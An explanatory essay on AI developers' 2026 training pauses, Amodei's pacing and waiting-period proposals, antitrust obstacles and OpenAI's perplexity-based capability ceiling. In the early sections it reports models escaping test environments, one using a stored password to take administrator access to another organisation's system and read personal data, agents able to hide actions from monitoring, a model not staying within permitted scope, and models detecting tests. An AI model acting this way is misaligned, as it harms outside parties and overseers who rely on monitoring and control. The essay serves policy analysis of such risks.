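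In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several further vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

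During the same pause, on 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). About a month later, Zvi Mowshowitz was looking ahead to version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

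Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI had not yet made its pause public when Anthropic launched, so Anthropic probably did not plan the launch around it, and the timing is no sign of bad faith. But the launch does show that a developer that pauses risks falling behind its competitors. Mowshowitz thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model on the market and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI released its next versions.

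### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back a finished model, Mythos, before it held back a training run. In April it judged Mythos too dangerous for the public, and in October Amodei wrote on X that the company had kept the model back from February to June. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog that is critical of the company, quotes him as saying he thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

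Four of Anthropic's own models also got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An error in tests run with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, where it changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments.

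Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, disclosed these incidents in full. In the section on risks, Anthropic also revealed for the first time that it had recently delayed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. The company postponed the start of the run and had none under way to stop, although some headlines called the delay a halt.

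In his essay of 30 November, Amodei added the model's alignment as a second purpose of the delay. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. This can be true even though the company dealt with several incidents that year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

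Anthropic described the work it was doing in the meantime. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It was also building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what companies across the industry were finding with AI.

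Customers saw little of this, since a delay in pre-training affects products only months later, when the finished model would have come out. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it held some newer models back from general release until it could better detect misuse.

### What a six-week delay costs

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, the six-week delay amounts to roughly 1.7 points of progress (15 × 6/52). Epoch scored GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months later, at 167. The delay is equivalent to about a tenth of that 17-point difference.

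The other measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic has said that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, six weeks is about 0.345 of a doubling, which increases the length by a factor of about 1.27. A developer delayed by six weeks would therefore have a model capable of 10-hour tasks on the day it would otherwise have had one capable of 12.7-hour tasks.

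Whether six weeks is a lot depends on the size of the lead. Amodei called it "very substantial" given how short he thinks the leads are, at a few months over domestic rivals and six to twelve months over China. The same rates can be used to express those leads as differences in ability.

**How much of a lead six weeks would use up**

| Lead | Index points | Ratio of task lengths | Share used up |
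|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 | 1.7 | 46% |
| 4 months | 5 | 2 | 35% |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 12 months | 15 | 8 | 12% |

A six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead over an American rival three months behind. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese developer if Amodei's range is right, but he presents that range as close to a maximum. For a related gap, Epoch estimates that open models, which anyone can download and which include several of the leading Chinese ones, trail closed models by only about four months, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Six weeks would be about a third of a four-month lead. On any of these figures Anthropic would still be ahead after one such delay, but two in a row would erase a three-month lead, and three would erase a four-month one.

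The calculation assumes that rivals keep working at full speed and that the finished model arrives exactly six weeks late. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the loss. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had also lost some time in two pauses totaling 25 days, though these stopped only part of its work. Anthropic's researchers can also keep improving their methods while they wait, in which case the model they start in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. But METR estimates that Anthropic has recently been improving its models about twice as fast. If that doubling applied to this index, the loss would rise to around 3.5 points.

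The financial cost is harder to estimate. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If a new model earns most of its money in its first six months, a six-week delay takes up nearly a quarter of that period. Customers would keep using the older models, so the company would not lose all the revenue, but some might leave for a competitor's newer model. Anthropic has also promised at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it must pay whether or not it is training anything. Idle chips would therefore be very expensive, although the company can use them to serve customers or for other research.

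### Whether anyone outside can tell

No outsider saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. Tech Trenches's main criticism is that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. In June the blog had dismissed Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did so as a pledge the company would never have to keep. In its view, the new delay does not depend on rivals, but Anthropic can still end it at any time.

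In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and moved its computers on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. That would look the same as a deliberate pause, and nothing the company has published rules it out. Developers do not announce when pre-training starts, so there is no normal schedule to compare with this one.

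The prospectus is the best evidence that there was a delay. Tech Trenches accepts that there was one because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic disclosed the delay as a business risk five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure, and warned that its precautions could slow its progress relative to competitors. But the prospectus supports only the claim that the delay lasted more than a month. It does not establish how firm the November date was or whether the computers did other profitable work.

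Moving staff is a sacrifice that is harder to fake, because thousands of employees would know if it had not happened. The 100 or more people are about 2% of a workforce of some 5,300, but they include senior technical leaders whom a company in a race would normally want on its next model. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that an employee would expose the company if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That is plausible if the company lied outright, but employees would be less likely to expose an optimistic account of a schedule that was already slipping.

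Investors did not appear to treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but the rise is weak evidence because an index provider added the company to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus is more informative. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that apart from admitting evaluators it would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He also found that its central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. A six-week delay is compatible with that plan, so a delay long enough to threaten it would be a much better test of the company's intentions.

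The commenter Afterimage argued that Anthropic would not fake a pause now, because it would be risking its reputation for a small gain, but might do so in the last few months before superintelligence. If so, delays like this one give less reason to trust the company in those months, when that trust would matter most.

### Restraint after an incident and in advance

An incident gives a company a reason to stop that few people inside it will dispute. OpenAI shut down its container service on the day it discovered the compromise, and in September it stopped most work on its strongest models without waiting for competitors to do the same. Outsiders can also track the restraint more easily when an incident has a victim. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised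 activity by its agents.

The weakness of pausing after an incident is that the company tends to repair the fault that caused it and then carry on. OpenAI spent August separating its research systems from the internet. Just over three weeks after it restarted its largest run, another model escaped through a configuration error, and the exercise that followed found more ways to escape. Closing known security holes is a sensible condition for ending a pause over security, but it does not show that a model will behave well if it finds an unknown one. Such a pause also begins only after the harm has happened, and with a more capable model the first incident could be too large to learn from.

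GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case. OpenAI held back the model after it failed a test, before the public had access. A measured result led to a stop, much as Anthropic's 2023 policy should have worked, although OpenAI stopped only the release and had already trained the model. The decision also set OpenAI back in a way that customers and competitors could see, since it had planned to release the model within weeks.

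A company that adopts restraint in advance can address dangers before they cause an incident and choose the least disruptive moment to pause. Anthropic delayed a run that had not begun, so it did not have to leave a model half-trained and had time to reassign its staff. But it had no failure to repair, and it has not published the standard that the security and alignment work must meet before January. A company in that position can justify starting on time almost as easily as it justified the delay.

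Anthropic's own circumstances also made the choice easier. When it announced the delay it had, in Mowshowitz's judgement, the best model available, and it had earlier held Mythos back while it believed it was several months ahead. Its revised policy makes a pause conditional on having a lead, and no case from 2026 shows a company delaying in advance while clearly behind. Better protection for the weights also serves Anthropic commercially, because anyone who stole them would get an expensive model for free. The time spent on alignment is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic will give up for safety, but the company has not said how much of the six weeks that is.

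## The plan to pace the frontier

When Anthropic and OpenAI held back their own models, their competitors kept working. Between July and December 2026, a proposal to slow all frontier developers together grew from a one-sentence request by employees into an outline, written mostly by Amodei, for a federal law.

### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, asked the United States government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It did not specify who would use the tools, when, or how far a slowdown should go. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

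Many of the 1,386 signatories direct the research they want to be able to slow. They include Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although Zuckerberg, who runs the company, sees no need for a general slowdown.

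About a hundred signatories added personal comments, which show much less agreement than the list of names suggests. Sutskever wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped governance would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

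John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the most modest reason. He wanted it to become common knowledge that coordination might be needed, so that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it too. In the assurance game described earlier, this could make each developer think the others were more likely to slow down. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

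### The three steps and who endorsed them

In his September essay, Amodei turned the request into a three-step plan, though the steps did not have to happen strictly in order. In the first step, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

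The second step is an agreement among companies in democratic countries. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out several possible forms. The companies could agree that once a model reaches a certain success rate at exploiting software flaws, it must pass specified alignment tests before anyone develops or deploys it further. They could also restrict the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

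In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as part of these talks. By November, Amodei was proposing that American law set such a limit without waiting for a global agreement.

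Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the essay within hours, but none of them named a limit on progress that he would accept. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and made the only specific promise, which was to give evaluators access. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Hassabis said that the details needed working through but the "direction is correct for meeting this critical moment" (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*).

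OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety in private for weeks and were reportedly working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Altman reportedly told his staff that the companies would have to create the body without relying on the United States government to lead. That was realistic, since Trump had called the danger a hoax. But Amodei had said that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

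### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei presented Congress with five principles for legislation, which would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of the principles.

**Amodei's five principles, November 2026**

| Principle | What the law would require or allow | What Anthropic has done |
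|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training, internal use and release; disclosure of serious incidents | A designated officer approves assessments before more powerful training runs |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or a licensed third party; power to block training, internal use or release | Engaged outside organisations to test and review some models |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Admitted a team from METR |
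| Waiting period | About 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve the next; an agency could extend it | A 14-day trial |
| Pacing by capability | Power to stop training or deployment if safeguards do not match the model's abilities | Delayed its next training run and held back some releases |

Together the principles cover every stage from the start of training to release. The fifth principle resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. A law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which largely addresses its objection to pausing alone. A regulator would decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

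Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability, so a company that failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the resulting harm, even if it complied with every AI regulation.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doesn't know how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its own separate scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, submit one document to satisfy the law and use another for its real decisions.

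### The wait before a model helps build the next

The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from models writing code to filter data, as they have for years, to full self-improvement. A law listing which tasks along this spectrum are too dangerous would be hard to write, so he instead proposes restricting when a new model may be used. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study a new model before it helped develop its successor.

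In its trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. During that time, it may still use the model for security and safety research once it has judged the model safe for internal use. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

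Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a generation of models and cannot start on the next until the latest model is available to help. With no wait, it produces about 3.0 generations a year (365 ÷ 120). With a 14-day wait, each generation takes 134 days, which gives 2.7 a year. A 60-day wait gives 2.0 and a 90-day wait gives 1.7. The trial's 14-day wait would therefore slow the company by about 10%, and the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33% to 43%.

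Häggström made a similar calculation to show how little the trial would achieve. If six more generations would take AI beyond human control, a 14-day wait before each would gain 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would gain roughly 12 to 18 months, towards the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

Both calculations assume that no work goes on in parallel, but some probably does. METR found that three of Anthropic's unreleased models had finished training in July, August–September and September–October, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If each took close to 120 days to develop, the work must have overlapped. Some may be variants rather than full generations, so their dates don't establish how long a generation takes. But Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic's prospectus also describes a continuous, overlapping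 release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier.

Researchers could carry on with the previous model during the wait. If they worked at a fraction *r* of the speed the new model would allow, a wait of *w* days would add *w*(1 − *r*) days to each generation instead of *w*. When *r* is 0.9, for example, a 60-day wait would add only six days.

**Generations a year, if one takes 120 days without a wait**

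| Wait | Work stops (*r* = 0) | Half speed (*r* = 0.5) | Nearly full speed (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The only evidence on *r* is rough. In October's Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain, around double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this puts *r* at about 0.5. The true figure is probably higher, because several models separate the two polls and gains in individual productivity overstate the effect on the whole company. So at present, a 60-day wait would probably reduce the pace by less than a fifth, and the 14-day trial would have almost no effect.

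The best argument for the rule is that the wait would slow a company only slightly while people still direct the research, but would become a serious restraint as full self-improvement approached. If a new model could do work that its predecessor could not do at all, *r* would be close to zero and the company would lose nearly the whole waiting period. Generations might also become shorter, and if each took only 30 days, a 60-day wait would cut the number from about 12 a year to about four.

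A law would need careful definitions to have that effect. It would have to specify when training ends, since reinforcement learning can continue long after pre-training. It would also have to stop a company from avoiding the wait through a series of improvements, each too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". The exemption for safety research would be hard to apply, because an engineer who uses the new model to repair a training environment, so that later models cheat less, may also make those models more capable. Someone with access to the company's records would have to judge which purpose the work served.

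### How much access the evaluators have received

Embedded evaluators are supposed to make such judgements. In September Amodei promised them "permanent, employee-level access", quoted in Financial Express's *‘We must slow the pace’*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It withholds customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

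The first two exceptions are easy to justify and probably matter little for safety. Model architecture is more relevant, since the evaluators are meant to assess how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough, so the company decides when an evaluator needs them. METR also keeps its team's work hidden from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

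The right to publish was harder to negotiate. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The final terms don't let Anthropic veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a middle tier of evaluators who receive less information but can also publish without permission, and a bottom tier who need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

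METR's November assessment gives some idea of how such redactions work in practice, although Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the assessment was separate from the embedded scheme. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and could publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them. Anthropic's wish not to speed up its competitors is understandable, but it is a serious problem for a pacing agreement. Rivals would need to see evidence of how fast a company is improving its models, which is what the company has most reason to hide, so they would have to trust METR's conclusion instead.

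Mowshowitz thinks the promise has not fully held up in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. The size of the team is another limitation. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. They could more easily check one narrow commitment, such as the 14-day wait, if they had records of who used the new model and for what.

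Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and could end a voluntary arrangement. A law based on Amodei's third principle could remove these weaknesses by making access compulsory and letting an agency approve the evaluators.

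Government involvement could also make companies more guarded, because a company may tell its evaluators less if it expects a regulator to question them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is investigating how developers contain and disclose incidents. It plans to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

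### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

A company can admit evaluators or delay a model on its own without breaking competition law. Agreeing with its competitors to do the same is riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

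A pact to improve models more slowly could count as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight think that if a court decided this was the pact's sole purpose, even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. The Supreme Court rejected such an argument in 1978, when a society of engineers claimed that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Companies would be in a stronger position if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable.

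Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law would treat a pacing agreement. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have weakened their position by talking about a slowdown, when they could have proposed common safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is lawful as an ancillary restraint, a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, which reports both views, also describes a different risk, using a European case. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on reducing emissions, they agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. AI companies could likewise get into trouble if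 they treated a shared safety standard as the most any of them should do.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already brought a proposed class action against the developers. They say that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of their subscriptions and that the coordination began with the July statement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They accept that AI development needs to slow for safety but object to competitors arranging it privately. The July statement looks like weak evidence of a conspiracy, because its signatories were asking the government to act, and American law generally protects such joint petitions. Musk's three-word endorsement is not much stronger evidence, but detailed talks about limits would strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

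The companies have asked for protection from antitrust law, though they disagree about how much they need. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver, and that the companies did not need one to work together on safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors.

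Officials have offered less than an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, considers existing law flexible enough and has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a planned collaboration. One possible model is the 2014 federal policy on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. However, it does not settle whether they may discuss how fast to develop models or when to release them. A statute on joint research also gives only partial protection. The general guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by summer 2026,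 according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Officials are therefore most encouraging about the kind of cooperation that was least likely to be illegal. Altman is right that companies can begin with evaluators and shared safety research without an exemption, but a joint limit on progress may need one. The November proposal largely avoids this problem because each company would obey a waiting period set by Congress, so the companies would not have to agree on anything with one another. However, Congress would have to pass a law to set that period, and the president has shown no sign of wanting one.

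### Incumbents, regulators and the strength of the plan

Some critics of the plan think it would give too much power to a few companies or officials, while others think it would hardly restrain anyone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. AI Central argues that if Congress required safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, smaller companies and developers of open models would have to pay to build what the leading companies already have.

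Amodei's main answer is that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which are few and rich. This protects small companies but not one that is about to catch up, and the established developers would strongly influence where the threshold was set. The objection also applies more to some principles than to others. The fixed costs of audits and evaluators burden a new competitor most. A waiting period needs little extra staff, and if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, a follower could catch up while the leader waited. Such a rule would be an odd choice for a company trying to protect its lead, though it would also make the leader more eager to weaken it.

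Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the regulator, complaining that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. A government might use an agency's power to block training to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured. Amodei wants clear procedures for blocking a model, and American courts can review what agencies do. But the agency could lengthen the waiting period "substantially" at its discretion, and a fair law would have to specify what evidence justifies an extension and how long it can last. The agency is at least as likely to be too lax under an administration that calls the danger a hoax. Its appointees could leave every wait at the minimum and never block a model. Letting states go further and keeping companies liable for harm would provide some protection.

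Others consider the plan far too weak for the danger that Amodei himself describes. The kind of swarm he fears could be possible within a year, but his company's trial lasts only 14 days per model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days on its own. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

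Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step" and an experiment, so it is unfair to judge the whole plan by it. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days, it could lose much of its lead, which he estimates at a few months. It would lose less if its researchers could work nearly as fast with the previous model, and it could then accept a trial longer than 14 days. If they could not, the wait would slow development more than its critics suppose, and there would be a better case for imposing it on everyone.

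The fifth principle is a stronger reply to the charge of weakness, because a regulator could use it to stop a model for as long as its safeguards fell short. The stop would have no 90-day limit and could last indefinitely if nobody learned how to make the next level of capability safe. Amodei presumably expects such stops to be short, since he believes developers can build AI safely. Someone who doubts this could still support the principle if the standards were strict and the company seeking permission did not write them.

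## OpenAI's proposed ceiling on model capability

Amodei's fifth principle would let a regulator stop a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards, which requires a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one eight days earlier, on 22 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and agree not to pass certain scores until they can monitor their models better. Altman endorsed the idea, and on 30 November he and Brockman included it in their own call for limits on superintelligence. They described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

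Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pre-training and that the later stages elicit them, so he would watch for them during pre-training. Ordinary benchmarks also become outdated. Those that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were of little use by the time of GPT-4, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout.

### How the score works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester runs it on text that it did not see in training and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, *L*, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over *n* tokens:

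*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose the test text is a short line of code, "return total;", which the model reads as three tokens. The probabilities here are invented.

**A three-token example**

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| ; | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.77 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, here about 2.15. This means that, on average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a ceiling on capability is set as a minimum score.

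OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which developers normally calculate with natural logarithms, so its figures are most likely in nats. Some definitions, such as the one in Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, use base 2 and give the result in bits. An agreement would have to name the base, because a limit of 0.76 bits is only 0.53 nats. A developer who read the limit as bits could build a far more capable model than one who read it as nats.

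### OpenAI's published series

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The third column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores are in nats.

**Log-perplexity and what OpenAI observed**

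| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
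| Next window | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times (*e* to the power 15) the probability that GPT-4 does.

OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before it moved to the model at 0.76. Pachocki recalled that answers then arrived one after another in a single Slack thread, and he thinks deep learning research could change as abruptly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects that many basic advances in pre-training could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. He also expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, though OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

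That last admission limits what the series can do. It matches abilities to scores after the fact, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting this work, remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which score. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows the lower score caused the jump, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. An earlier comment, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, made a similar objection that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of test text.

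The shape of the curve is also in question. OpenAI's scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply during 2026. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

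OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the series may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually covers the same text in fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Some of the flat stretch could therefore hide real progress.

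### The ceiling and the milestone

Under Pachocki's rule, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). A further limit and milestone would then apply. He also wants common standards for testing the models and attacking their safety cases before anyone uses the models.

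Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly made more powerful training depend on whether safeguards were ready. Pachocki would have companies make the commitment jointly and tie it to a score that developers can check throughout pre-training. A company could stop a run as the score approached the limit, before it had a finished model it might be tempted to use. How long it stopped would depend on the monitoring research, whereas Amodei's waiting period ends after a set number of days unless an agency extends it.

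Pachocki suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as the milestone. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another AI system can read it for signs of deception or sabotage. According to Business Today, Brockman has said that this monitoring may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective too, partly because models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. He thinks AI will help with monitoring research, but probably not fast enough to match a full acceleration in pre-training.

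Boaz Barak of OpenAI explained the rule by describing a feedback loop in which clever ideas lower the score, a lower score means a better model, and better models are better at having clever ideas. He does not think people should race around that loop to the point of having models they cannot monitor, align and control.

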